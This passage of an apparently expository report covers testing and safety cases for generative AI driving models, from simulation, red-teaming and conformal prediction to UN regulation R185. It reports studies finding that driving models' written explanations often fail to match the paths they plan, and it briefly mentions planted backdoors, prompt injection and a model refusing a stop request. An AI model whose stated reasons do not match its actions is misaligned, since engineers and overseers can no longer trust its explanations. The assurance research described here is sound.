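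A test set can also miss a common fault if it contains few situations that trigger it. Cercola, Luo and colleagues found such a fault in Alpamayo 1.5 (*Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, 2026). They selected 273 moments from recorded drives in which the car was moving and a stationary object stood 8 to 45 metres ahead. The model's planned paths hit the object in only 2.5 per cent of samples. Most of these objects were vehicles parked at the kerb, and the driver had no need to brake. When they placed obstacles directly in the lane in the CARLA simulator, 58.1 per cent of the planned paths hit them.

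Recorded drives rarely contain the dangerous version of a situation because human drivers avoid it. In nuScenes, a widely used collection of recorded drives, Cercola and colleagues found only a few images in which a moving car was still approaching a stationary obstacle at speed.

They also tested the model in closed loop, where it could replan as the car got closer. In 24 reconstructed scenes, the vehicle ahead stopped and the car had to brake to avoid it. The car slowed down but still hit the vehicle in 13 of the scenes. When the same vehicle kept driving, there were no such collisions, so the difference came from the stop, not the location.

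Engineers can use the driving record to estimate roughly how much a list of scenarios leaves out. Suppose they sort N unusual events into types, and n₁ of these types have occurred exactly once. The probability that the next unusual event belongs to a new type is then about n₁/N, an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good. With 10,000 events and 200 types seen once, the probability is about 2 per cent. The estimate depends on how finely the engineers define the types, and it doesn't measure how dangerous the new types will be.

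### What makes a simulation credible

A simulator lets engineers repeat a dangerous scene thousands of times and change one detail at a time. The result applies to the road only if the simulated car, sensors and road users behave like real ones in the respects that matter to the test. Engineers can check this by staging some of the scenes on a test track. They compare how far the real and the simulated car travel before stopping, when the system detects the obstacle, and which path the planner chooses. Close agreement supports the simulator for similar scenes, but not for a snowstorm if all the track tests took place in dry weather. (Regulators have their own conditions for accepting simulated results.)

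Images that look convincing to people can still differ in ways that affect a model. Cercola and colleagues trained a small detector to tell from Alpamayo's internal state whether something was blocking the lane. The detector still worked at new locations in the CARLA simulator, but it could no longer separate scenes with an obstacle from those without one in NuRec, a simulator that reconstructs scenes from recorded drives. Given this failure, test results from either simulator can't be assumed to hold on the road.

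The same experiments show why a simulated test needs a comparison run. When the team inserted a stationary vehicle into 24 NuRec scenes, the car had a frontal collision in about four out of five runs. But it also had one in about a quarter of the unedited scenes. Without the comparison runs, the team would have attributed too many collisions to the obstacle.

Some newer simulators are themselves generative models. One type, the driving world model, generates the video that the car's cameras would record after each action. Wayve's GAIA-2, introduced in 2025, produces video for several cameras at once. Engineers can specify the car's movement, the positions of other road users, the weather and the road layout, so they can request scenes too dangerous to stage.

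A world model can make the same kinds of mistake as the planner it is meant to test. In the video it generates, a pedestrian may vanish behind a van and never reappear, or a car may stop in an impossibly short distance. A conventional simulator stores the position of every object, but the video consists only of pixels, so someone has to check that the requested pedestrian is there and at the right distance.

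The verification competition included a small version of this problem, with images of at most 64 by 64 pixels. One network generates an image of a vehicle at a requested distance, and another estimates the distance from the image. The tools had to prove that the estimate stays close to the requested distance. Such a proof shows only that the two networks agree, and both could be wrong about the distance.

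Like a learned monitor, a world model trained on the same data as the planner can miss the planner's weaknesses. If that data has no overturned trailers, the world model may not generate a realistic one, and the test then won't reveal that the planner can't handle it.

Generated images that look realistic to people may still be unreliable for testing a driving model. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, used a generative image editor to remove objects from recorded scenes. Five people rated the edits 4.61 out of 5 on average for realism and quality. The team still had to discard some images, for example when the red glow of a removed car's tail lights remained. A driving model may also react to traces that people don't notice, and adversarial images are designed to cause such reactions.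 Generated scenes are therefore most useful for discovering faults, which engineers can confirm on a track. A failure rate measured only in generated scenes is much weaker evidence than a fault confirmed this way.

### Why an unsuccessful search is weak evidence

In red-teaming, people or programs search for inputs that make a system fail. A confirmed failure proves that a fault exists. If the search finds nothing, the system may have no faults, or the search may not have been good enough to find them.

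The zero-failure bound used for road tests doesn't apply to red teaming, because it requires tests that resemble ordinary use, and a red team chooses its inputs by intuition or by algorithm. If 10,000 attempts cause no failure, the team can't claim that the system fails in fewer than 3 of 10,000 real requests, or that the next attacker won't succeed.

One verification benchmark uses networks with counterexamples deliberately built in so that standard search methods would have trouble finding them. The verification tool α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 45 of the 60 properties. SuperSimple, a basic tool that begins with one of these standard searches, found none. An engineer who relied on that search alone would have seen no sign of a fault. Most faults are not hidden deliberately, but a backdoor planted by a dishonest supplier would be.

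A carmaker can learn more by hiring two red teams that work independently. Suppose one finds 20 faults, the other finds 15, and 10 faults appear on both lists. The team with 15 has found half of the other team's 20, so its own list probably contains about half of all faults. That suggests a total of

20 × 15 / 10 = 30

Together the teams have found 25 faults, so about 5 remain. The true number is higher if some faults are hard for everyone to find, which is likely when both teams use the same methods. A useful report therefore states how long the team searched, what it knew about the system and which methods it tried.

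### Conformal prediction

Uncertainty estimates offer a different kind of evidence, because they can tell the car how far to trust an individual output. Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to set a limit for future ones. Suppose a model estimates the distance to the obstacle ahead. Engineers collect 999 scenes that played no part in training, measure the true distance in each and record the size of the error. These errors are the calibration scores. If the engineers want the limit to fail in at most 1 per cent of new scenes, they sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one at position

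k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ = ⌈1,000 × 0.99⌉ = 990

where n is the number of scores, α is the error target and the brackets mean rounding up. If the 990th smallest error is 4 metres, the car adds a margin of 4 metres to every estimate. An estimate of 50 metres then means that the obstacle is between 46 and 54 metres away, and the car plans for 46.

If a new scene comes from the same source as the 999, its error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it is among the 10 largest, which has a probability of at most 10 in 1,000. This argument doesn't depend on how the model works, so it applies to networks of any size. Two tools in the verification competition use conformal prediction for networks that are too large for their other methods, though the resulting guarantee is only probabilistic.

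The guarantee is an average over all scenes. Suppose 2 per cent of scenes are foggy, and the limit fails in 40 per cent of those and in 0.2 per cent of the others. The overall failure rate is

0.02 × 0.4 + 0.98 × 0.002 ≈ 0.01

which meets the target, although the limit is almost useless in fog. It is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 999 scores, about one set in 20 leaves a true failure rate of roughly 1.6 per cent or more. Rarer failures need more data. A target of 1 in 10,000 requires at least 9,999 calibration scores, and the threshold is then the largest error among them.

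The assumption most likely to fail is that new scenes come from the same source as the calibration scenes. A distance estimator that Cercola and colleagues built on Alpamayo's internal state had an average error of 2.20 metres at one group of simulated sites and 3.28 metres at another group with a different layout and appearance. A limit calibrated at the first group would probably fail more often than intended at the second. New roadworks, a different camera or the first snow could have the same effect on a real car. Consecutive images also violate the assumption, because 999 images from one afternoon's drive resemble one another far more than they resemble images of next month's traffic.

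For spoken commands, the method produces a list instead of a distance. The car keeps every command whose score lies within the threshold, and the list contains the right command at least 99 per cent of the time. If it contains both "left" and "right", the car asks the driver. The guarantee is an average over lists of all lengths, so a list with a single command may be right less often. If the score barely separates right answers from wrong ones, as Mammen and colleagues found for several VLMs, the guarantee still holds, but the lists become long and the car has to ask the driver often.

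Calibration is harder for open-ended conversation and planned paths because it needs a correct answer to compare with, and there may be many acceptable replies or ways around a parked van. Engineers can calibrate estimates of measurable quantities, such as the distance to the van, but the guarantee doesn't extend to the decision to overtake it.

### Do the stated reasons match the driving?

Several driving VLAs write a short explanation before they produce a path. A model can learn to produce plausible explanations and good paths without basing the paths on the explanations. If the car did act for the stated reason, the explanation would be valuable evidence that engineers could read after every test.

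Manalu and colleagues tested this by editing the explanation but not the images, then letting the model compute a new path. For example, they changed a decision to move right into one to move left. They subtracted the effect of a paraphrase to exclude sensitivity to wording. For Alpamayo 1.5, changing the decision moved the path an average of 0.64 metres more than the paraphrase did, about a fifth of the change caused by blanking all the cameras. For ORION, another driving model, changing the decision had no more effect than the paraphrase. A third model, AutoVLA, reacted more strongly to missing text than to text stating the wrong decision.

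They then compared unedited explanations with the paths that followed. The table covers only scenes in which the explanation described an upcoming move to the left or right.

| Model | Path ended on the stated side | Typical distance between "left" and "right" endpoints |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 187 of 202 | 7.06 m |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 59 of 121 | 0.27 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 71 of 155 | 0.01 m |

For the two Alpamayo models, the explanation predicted which side the car would end up on about as well as a coin toss would. Part of the difference from AutoVLA may come from the kind of manoeuvre. Alpamayo's explanations include small movements within the lane, and on a road that bends left, a car that moves slightly right can still end up further left than it started. AutoVLA's 7 metres probably reflect full turns, which are easier to match. Whatever the cause, an explanation that doesn't show where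 the car is going is a poor account of its driving.

Cercola and colleagues found a similar gap in braking. They placed a stopped vehicle 8 metres ahead of the car and turned it from facing along the lane to standing across it. The share of Alpamayo 1.5's explanations that called for a stop rose from 10.4 to 99.0 per cent, yet the average planned distance grew by 0.41 metres. Turning the vehicle also changed the image, so this test alone doesn't isolate the effect of the explanation. In a separate test on 120 recorded scenes, swapping only the explanation changed the planned distance less than removing any other input did. The planner mostly continued at the car's recent speed, and removing the record of the car's recent motion had about ten times the effect of blanking the cameras.

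A simple classifier could detect the obstacle in the model's internal state almost perfectly, and the planner was able to brake. When the team fed the obstacle's exact position into the path generation as a constraint, the share of paths that hit it fell from 58.1 to 14.5 per cent. A carmaker that read only the explanations would have concluded that the model handled these scenes well.

Explanations are better evidence of what a model has detected. When Manalu and colleagues removed an object from the images, the explanations no longer mentioned it in any of the cases they evaluated. Explanations might therefore be used to warn of hazards. In one test by Cercola and colleagues, a detector based on the model's visual data caught 71 per cent of hazards. Adding the explanations raised this to 87 per cent, but also raised the false alarm rate from 11 to 18 per cent. With a better visual detector,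 adding the explanations raised the share of hazards caught by less than one percentage point and the false alarm rate by almost 17 points.

An explanation should therefore count as evidence of why the car acted only if the carmaker has shown, for that exact model, that changing the stated reason changes the path accordingly. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of reasoning in driving models, points out that a faster model may keep the performance gained from training on explanations but lose the link between explanation and action.

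### Repeating the tests

A generative planner that draws its starting noise at random can pass a test and then fail the same test when it is repeated. If the planner fails a scenario in 10 per cent of draws, a single run will usually miss the fault. Engineers need 29 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05.

Fixing the random numbers makes a failure reproducible, which helps engineers find its cause, but it tests only one of the possible outputs. Engineers should therefore vary the numbers when looking for faults. Even with fixed numbers, a different chip or software version may round differently and change a borderline result. For this reason, Ladner and colleagues fixed the software version and the type of processor used to check counterexamples. A carmaker also needs to run at least some tests on the computer that goes into the car.

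The repetitions take a lot of computing time but are feasible. If 1,000 scenarios last 20 seconds each and the model plans ten times a second, 29 runs of each scenario require 5.8 million plans. Alpamayo 1.5 took 2.3 seconds per plan in the experiments by Cercola and colleagues. At that speed, the tests would take 154 days on one processor, or about a day and a half on 100.

After a change to the model, engineers have to repeat the proofs, calibration and scenario tests. A proof applies only to the exact parameters it was computed for, and a conformal threshold only to the model that produced the calibration scores. For scenario tests, engineers have to compare the two versions scenario by scenario, because a lower total can include new failures. If the old version failed 30 of 1,000 scenarios and the new one fails 25, 10 of those 25 may be scenarios that the old version passed, and engineers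 have to explain each of those 10 before release.

Engineers also have to retest after changes to the standing instructions, the sensor message format or the sampling settings. Even scenarios hidden from developers lose their value once the results influence the design, so the carmaker has to replace them from time to time.

When a cabin assistant runs in the model developer's data centre, the carmaker may not know that the model has changed. It can send the same test requests every day and compare the answers, but this detects only changes that affect the answers to those requests.

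## Can a safety case be made for a model trained by someone else?

A carmaker with test results, proofs and a monitor still has to explain why these together make the car safe enough to sell. It does so in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. A safety case normally covers a system that the carmaker or its suppliers designed for that use. If the system is a general-purpose LLM, the carmaker is still responsible for the car but may never see the model's training data, its parameters (weights) or a record of the model developer's changes.

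### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "The LLM picks the wrong direction in at most 1 of 10,000 spoken lane-change requests". The evidence might be a test in which the model handled 30,000 recorded requests without such an error. The argument is the reasoning for why the test supports the claim. Here, it has to show that the recordings resemble what drivers say and that the car uses the same model that was tested.

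Engineers often draw the argument as a tree in goal structuring notation (GSN), which gives each element its own shape:

- A rectangle is a goal, GSN's word for a claim.
- A parallelogram is a strategy, which explains how engineers break a goal into smaller ones.
- A circle is a solution, a reference to a piece of evidence.
- A box with rounded ends gives context, such as the roads the claim applies to.
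- An oval holds an assumption or a justification.
- A small diamond under a goal means that nobody has finished the argument for it.

For the spoken lane change, the top rectangle might read "Spoken lane changes are acceptably safe", with the context "on motorways, with a supervising driver". The strategy is to deal with each hazard separately. The hazard of a lane change in the wrong direction has two goals below it. One limits the LLM's errors to 1 in 10,000, and the other requires the remaining safeguards to stop at least half of them. Each branch ends in a circle with a test report.

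Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, caution that GSN organises an argument but gives little help in judging whether the evidence is good enough. Some teams also draw the argument tree only after making their decisions.

### Defeaters and Assurance 2.0

A defeater is a reason to doubt a step in the argument. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three types, which the spoken lane change can illustrate:

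| Type | What it casts doubt on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim itself | On a test drive, a request for the right lane produced a move to the left |
| Undermining | The evidence | The speakers in the test read their requests aloud in a quiet room |
| Undercutting | The step from evidence to claim | The test was sound, but the developer has since replaced the model |

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) requires a safety case to include a search for defeaters. It also calls for each step to be deductive, meaning that the parent claim must be true if the claims below it are. An argument that deals with five hazards separately is deductive only if there are no other hazards, so it needs a side claim that the list is complete, backed by separate evidence. Engineers who cannot supply that evidence have to acknowledge the gap.

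Evidence must also distinguish a true claim from a false one. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest comparing how likely the evidence e would be if the claim c were true and if it were false, for example with the measure

weight = (P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c))

which is positive for strong evidence, near zero for weak evidence and negative for evidence against the claim. Suppose the model really errs once in 300,000 requests. It then has a 90 per cent chance of getting through the 30,000 test requests without an error. If it errs more than once in 10,000, the chance is at most 5 per cent. The weight is at least (0.90 − 0.05) / (0.90 + 0.05), or about 0.89. Now suppose the test used last month's model and the developer won't say what has changed. The old result might be almost as likely whether or not the new model is good enough, say 0.90 against 0.85, and the weight falls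 to 0.03. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly recommend rough ratings such as "low" and "high" instead of numbers, but the same comparison applies.

Engineers can resolve a defeater by refuting it, by changing the system or the argument, or by accepting it as a residual doubt. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) treats a case as incomplete until they have resolved every potential defeater. By Bloomfield and Rushby's standard, a case is finished when no remaining credible doubt would change its conclusion. This standard is hard to meet with a bought model because engineers can't search for doubts in training records they have never seen.

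### What the manufacturer cannot see

The best-known method for building a safety case around machine learning comes from the University of York. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to a pedestrian emergency braking system and counts 34 pieces of evidence it generates. AMLAS assumes that the writer of the safety case controls development from data collection onwards. The last column of the table compares this with the situation of a manufacturer that uses an LLM running on its developer's servers.

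| AMLAS stage | What it requires | What the manufacturer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Safety requirements for the component, based on the vehicle's hazards | All of it |
| Safety requirements | The same requirements in a form that engineers can test on a model | All of it, if it can specify the task |
| Data | Data requirements, separate datasets for development and verification, and a log of decisions | Collect its own test data |
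| Learning | Creation and internal testing of the model | Nothing, because the developer has already trained it |
| Verification | Tests meant to find the model's breaking point | Test the answers, but not inspect the model |
| Deployment | Integration into the vehicle and tests of the result | All of it, until the developer changes the model |

The data stage of AMLAS assumes that engineers have a great deal of control over the training data. In one example, a system has to recognise 43 road signs at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and with eight degrees of obstruction, which makes 43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856 combinations. Engineers check which combinations are missing from the data, such as a half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain early in the morning, and justify each gap. Nobody can do this for the web text used to train an LLM. In the York and Jaguar Land Rover paper, Feakins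 and colleagues describe the move from traceable data to web-scale training as a fundamental shift for makers of safety-critical systems.

AMLAS also requires engineers to hide the verification data from the developers. A manufacturer can record test requests and keep them secret, but it reveals them to the developer as soon as it sends them to the developer's server.

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025) notes that established safety practice depends on being able to see the design, and leaves open whether that practice can work for general-purpose AI. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in their safety frameworks, but these may not give a vehicle manufacturer the evidence it needs. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, developers' safety cases often concentrate on catastrophic risks. Even a flawless case about those risks would not show whether the model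 steers a car in time. The paper also says that developers tend to argue at the time of release that tests have found no dangerous behaviour, whereas aviation engineers argue that an aircraft is safe because of decisions they made throughout its design, with test flights as only part of the evidence.

### The York and Jaguar Land Rover argument

Feakins and colleagues drew a GSN argument for an LLM that turns speech into driving commands. The top goal covers the LLM-controlled feature within a particular vehicle architecture and a defined use. Below it, they split one hazardous event, delayed steering, by cause, with one branch for value misalignment and another for latency.

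The alignment branch first needs a definition of what alignment means for this car, because the AI literature offers several. It then follows the model through selection, evaluation and the addition of guardrails. The selection goal has two parts, the model's general behaviour and its behaviour in the car. Feakins and colleagues match each measure that ISO/PAS 8800 suggests for value alignment to a practical solution:

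| Measure in ISO/PAS 8800 | Practical solution | Who can carry it out |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial testing | Tests for harmful capabilities in general or for failures in the car | Developer and manufacturer |
| Ethical framework | A published method for arguing that the system is ethically acceptable | Manufacturer |
| Value specification | Written instructions to the model | Manufacturer |
| Reward modelling | Further training on judgements by people or another model | Mostly the developer, because of the cost |
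| Robustness testing | Tests with varied input on a well-defined task | Manufacturer |

Written instructions are the easiest of these measures to apply and the hardest to defend in a safety case. Some researchers object that they rely on the component whose behaviour is in doubt to obey them. Feakins and colleagues regard such instructions as unproven in safety-critical uses until somebody tests them in context.

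They base the latency branch on ISO 21448. Its controls are the computing hardware, the choice of model, and continuous testing and monitoring.

Neither branch is complete. For evaluation and fine-tuning, Feakins and colleagues conclude from the errors in their own experiment that a manufacturer would have to fine-tune a model thoroughly for its task. They leave the goal for a safety monitor open because it is unclear how one would work. The latency goal lacks adequate evidence because most of the models they tested answered too slowly for safe steering. A smaller or faster model could supply that evidence without changing the argument. A new model alone would not complete the alignment branch, because both the definition and the monitor are unsettled.

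The two branches also omit some possible causes of delayed steering, such as a prompt injection or an invented obstacle, which Feakins and colleagues leave to future work. Under Assurance 2.0, the argument would need a side claim that the branches cover every cause, which nobody could currently support. The refusal in their experiment also concerned a request to stop, so it strictly belongs under a separate hazard.

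In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) started from the instructions a passenger might give. They analysed SimLingo, a driving VLA, in nine manoeuvres such as overtaking and reversing, and derived two reusable GSN patterns. The first is for arguing that the car rejects dangerous instructions, and the second is for arguing that it accepts safe ones. A safety case needs both, because a car that refused everything would satisfy the first. Yu and colleagues justify the second partly by the penalty points the car would otherwise collect in the CARLA simulator. On a road, the stronger reason is that a needless refusal can itself be dangerous.

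The context boxes limit their claim that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to the simulator. The last step of their procedure is to search the system's documentation and outputs for evidence that supports each of the lowest goals. A manufacturer can't complete that step for a goal about training if the developer doesn't share the documentation.

### Possible repairs

A manufacturer can choose an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the parameters, and freeze one version in the car. Cars on the road then run the same model that was tested, and the developer can't silently change it. Engineers can measure latency on the car's own computer and examine the model's internal state. They still don't know what data the developer trained it on, so they can't rule out a backdoor.

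A model with open weights is still hard to correct. Feakins and colleagues point out that deployers have limited means of making targeted changes to such models, and cite a 2023 finding that further training on apparently harmless data can have unintended consequences. A frozen model also keeps its faults until the manufacturer replaces it, and attackers can study its weights in the meantime.

A manufacturer can obtain some of the missing records by contract. It could ask for a list of data sources, a list of known failures, a guarantee that the same version will remain available for several years, and advance notice of every change. At three seconds per answer, replaying 30,000 recorded requests one after another takes 25 hours, so a few weeks' notice would leave time to repeat the test and study the failures. Engineers would not know what else to retest if the notice listed only "general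 improvements".

*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) proposes modular cases, in which a manufacturer builds its own case on those of its suppliers. The supplier's claim then has to provide what the manufacturer's argument is missing. "The server has run version 4.2 without changes since 1 March" could do this, but "The model is helpful and harmless" could not. Even with a contract, the manufacturer has only the developer's word unless an independent auditor can inspect the records. A developer whose customers mostly want a chatbot has little reason to accept such an audit for one carmaker.

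A company that specialises in driving is more likely to agree. Chen and colleagues, one of whom works at Wayve, have published a safety case template for a model that turns sensor data directly into driving. The template covers requirements, testing and the period after release, and groups the claims in each phase under people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and environment. Completing it requires access to all six.

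If the manufacturer trains the model itself, it can choose the data, keep the log, hold back the verification set and decide when anything changes. This closes most of the gaps in the AMLAS table, but only if the manufacturer trains the model from scratch. If it adds driving data to an existing language model, it knows only the later part of the training. AMLAS also focuses on supervised learning from a fixed dataset, especially for classification. It is less suited to a planner that generates paths, particularly if training also rewards the planner for its scores, as in the last stage of *Qwen-Drive-1.0*. Chen and colleagues add that AMLAS takes a lot of manual work and has little software support.

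The last way to repair the safety case is to claim less for the model. Hawkins and colleagues allow less demanding requirements for the learned component where conventional parts provide redundancy. Suppose the car discards any spoken command that is more than a second old, a conventional controller keeps it in its lane, and the driver can steer at any time. A late answer from the LLM then has no effect on the steering. The latency branch of the safety case no longer depends on a fast model. It needs only evidence that the timer and the lane-keeping work, which engineers know how to produce. If the driver also has to confirm the direction with the indicator stalk, a wrong answer can't move the car without a second mistake.

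For a closed model, this is the only one of the four repairs that a manufacturer can carry out without the developer's help, and it makes a convincing safety case possible today. It doesn't work for a VLA that steers continuously, because the car can't ignore the VLA's output and still drive normally. For such a VLA, the manufacturer needs training records as well as a monitor and a fallback.

### Does the method expose problems or hide them?

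The York argument supports the view that safety cases expose missing evidence. When Feakins and colleagues wrote down a goal for a safety monitor, they had to name the evidence supporting it, and they had none. A list of test results would not have revealed the omission.

The benefit depends on when engineers write the argument. Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, find that carmakers commonly treat it as a way of "wrapping up" at the end of development. They want engineers to draft it with the first design, when they can still change the car to close a gap. They also warn that people who collect evidence first tend to build the argument around whatever they have. This is especially tempting with a bought model, because the developer's published benchmark scores are free and plentiful.

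Critics object that the people who write a safety case usually want it to succeed. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) links this confirmation bias to severe accidents. In 2006, a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The official review found that the people who wrote its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe and had missed the danger that destroyed it. Engineers call the result of such an exercise "paper safety". The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that safety cases for advanced AI models harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* replies that a proper safety case organises the collection of evidence throughout development, but concedes that the cases written for such models so far may not do this.

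Outsiders can rarely tell which kind of case a carmaker has. Loba, Salem and colleagues (*Toward a Harmonized Approach*, 2025) observe that manufacturers' public safety reports often only imply an argument. Aurora, an American developer of self-driving trucks, has published the structure of its argument but not the evidence.

Recording defeaters helps only if the team writing the safety case can't dismiss them without explanation. *Defeater Cards* (2026) therefore recommends writing down why the team dismissed each one and what it assumed, so that reviewers can reconsider the dismissal when those assumptions change. It also warns that confidence scores can create an illusion of rigour. Bloomfield and Rushby consider competent outside reviewers a good defence against confirmation bias but note that they usually arrive late. For a bought model, outside reviewers would be most useful before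 the manufacturer signs the contract, while it can still demand records or choose another supplier.

### Language models as authors and critics

Safety cases are long and expensive to maintain, so researchers have tried using LLMs for part of the work. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2025) summarises the results. In a 2023 study, GPT-4 had moderate success at writing GSN arguments but lacked knowledge of the field. A 2025 comparison rated such arguments "relatively good", though not good enough to certify a critical system without human work. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) tested models as reviewers of four expert-written cases and found that people still have to refine the reviews.

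Finding defeaters looks like a more suitable task, because a bad suggestion wastes only the time it takes to reject it. *CoDefeater* (2024) reports early success. Deciding which suggestions are good is harder. Rohlinger and colleagues examined ratings of 171 AI-generated defeaters for two real cases, an adaptive cruise control and a protection system at CERN's particle accelerator. Two experts had scored each defeater from 0 to 2 on what the flaw was, where it lay and why it mattered. The table gives Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

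| Case | What | Where | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 0.38 | 0.44 | −0.02 |
| CERN protection system | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.15 |

When the two experts rated 75 defeaters in the cruise control case on why a flaw mattered, they agreed on 42, about as many as chance would produce. Both gave most of the defeaters the top score, so even matching ratings may not distinguish good defeaters from bad ones well. Rohlinger and colleagues trained a program to predict the ratings, and its predictions were more consistent with individual experts' ratings than the experts' ratings were with each other. The program makes reviews more uniform, but it learned from the same experts, so it can't be used to check whether they were right.

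In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (2025), NASA researchers Graydon and Lehman examined whether there was "any science behind the buzz". Rohlinger and colleagues report that Graydon and Lehman found some studies that count hazards and component failures as defeaters, although these are not flaws in an argument. An LLM that lists "the radar may fail" has repeated part of the hazard analysis without testing the reasoning.

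The difficulty of writing a safety case may also be a reason to leave it to people. Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, considers the possibility that engineers write good cases because they struggle with them. An engineer who has to explain why a month-old test still applies to today's model may notice that it doesn't, whereas an LLM can supply a fluent explanation before anyone at the carmaker has thought about the question.

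## What do regulators require?

Vehicle regulators set requirements for functions of a car, such as steering or driving itself, so the rules for a generative AI component depend on the function it serves. Few requirements apply to a model that picks music, while the most demanding apply to one that drives without supervision. The United Nations' World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted those rules for unsupervised driving on 24 June 2026, and they require a safety case for approval.

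In Europe, Japan and many other countries, a manufacturer needs type approval before it can sell a car. An authority examines a representative vehicle and its documents, and the approval then covers every car of that type. UN Regulations, written "R" and a number, set out what the authority examines. Applied to the roles a model can play, they look like this:

| Role of the model | UN Regulations | Main demand |
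|---|---|---|
| Cabin assistant without access to driving functions | R155, R156 | Protection against attack, controlled updates |
| Tool for engineers | None for the tool itself | The finished car meets every rule as usual |
| Explanations or advice while driving | R155, R156, and R171 or R185 if the advice is part of the driving system | As for the cabin assistant, plus clear information for the driver |
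| Level 2 driver assistance | R171, R155, R156 | A driver who keeps supervising |
| Automated driving system | R185, R155, R156 | Safe driving without supervision |

### One set of rules under two agreements

The forum voted twice on identical requirements, according to an AFP report in The Korea Herald. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose 62 parties include the EU, Japan and Britain. Countries that apply a regulation under this agreement accept one another's approvals, so a robotaxi approved in Germany would not need a second technical approval in Japan.

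Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26) falls under a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States, Canada and China. It provides no mutual recognition and doesn't bind carmakers directly. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each member is expected to start the process of adopting all or part of such a regulation into national law. A member that concludes it can't must tell the forum why.

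Press reports differ on when the rules take effect. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave a date roughly one month away, while the secretary of GRVA, the responsible UN working party, told AFP that it would be January 2027. January is the better date for R185, because the 1958 agreement gives its members six months to object to a new regulation. The vote itself established GTR 26, but a carmaker has to follow it only once a country has made it law.

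Under mutual recognition, many countries will rely on the judgement of one authority. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), part of a website that catalogues UN vehicle documents, records an exchange about a clause on the competencies of approval authorities. Switzerland asked whether the clause also applied to authorities that merely receive an approval, and Britain answered that it covered only those that grant one. A lenient authority could therefore let a weak system into every country that applies the regulation.

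R185 covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that it applies to automation at level 3 and above. It does not cover XPENG's VLA 2.0 as long as the company sells it as level 2 assistance.

### The level of a competent and careful driver

The central requirement is that the system be free of unreasonable safety risk and perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026). A fleet that is only better than the average driver would not meet this requirement.

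The regulation leaves manufacturers to work out what such a driver would do. Under draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, they should explain how they determined this level and how they allowed for national differences. They may model a reference driver, describe the behaviour they expect in each situation, or combine the two. The guidance does not rank either approach above the other.

R157, an older regulation covering automated lane keeping (a level 3 function), includes a reference driver. This driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive a risk, another 0.75 seconds to start braking, and then 0.6 seconds to reach a deceleration of 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s². At 30 metres per second on a motorway, the driver covers 34.5 metres before braking and about 68 metres while braking, so they can stop for a broken-down car that comes into view at least 103 metres ahead.

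A system that hits an obstacle first visible at 108 metres would fail this comparison. If the manufacturer instead assumed that the driver reacts a quarter of a second later, the stopping distance would be 110 metres and the same crash would count as unavoidable. Two manufacturers can therefore apply different standards under the same regulation, and the authority has to detect the difference.

### Management, safety case and tests

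The manufacturer must also have a safety management system and submit it to an audit. The system covers how the company organises safety work throughout the product's life. The draft guidance addresses safety policy, responsibilities, staff training and channels for reporting problems. For a company with a driving VLA, an auditor could ask who may release a retrained model, who can stop the release, and what happens when an engineer reports that the model planned a path through a parked van.

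A company can pass such an audit and still build a bad model, so the manufacturer must also submit a safety case for the automated driving system. The regulation sets no single limit, an approach that Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) contrasts with a "bright-line performance metric". Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum in March that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and reporting from the road than on strict pass/fail tests.

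That suits a component when nobody can list every situation it might face, but it puts a heavy burden on the assessor. Engineers disagree about how good a safety argument is, as the expert ratings of defeaters showed. In September 2026 Britain pointed out that some of R185's requirements have no matching assessment provision, and that some assessment provisions have no matching requirement.

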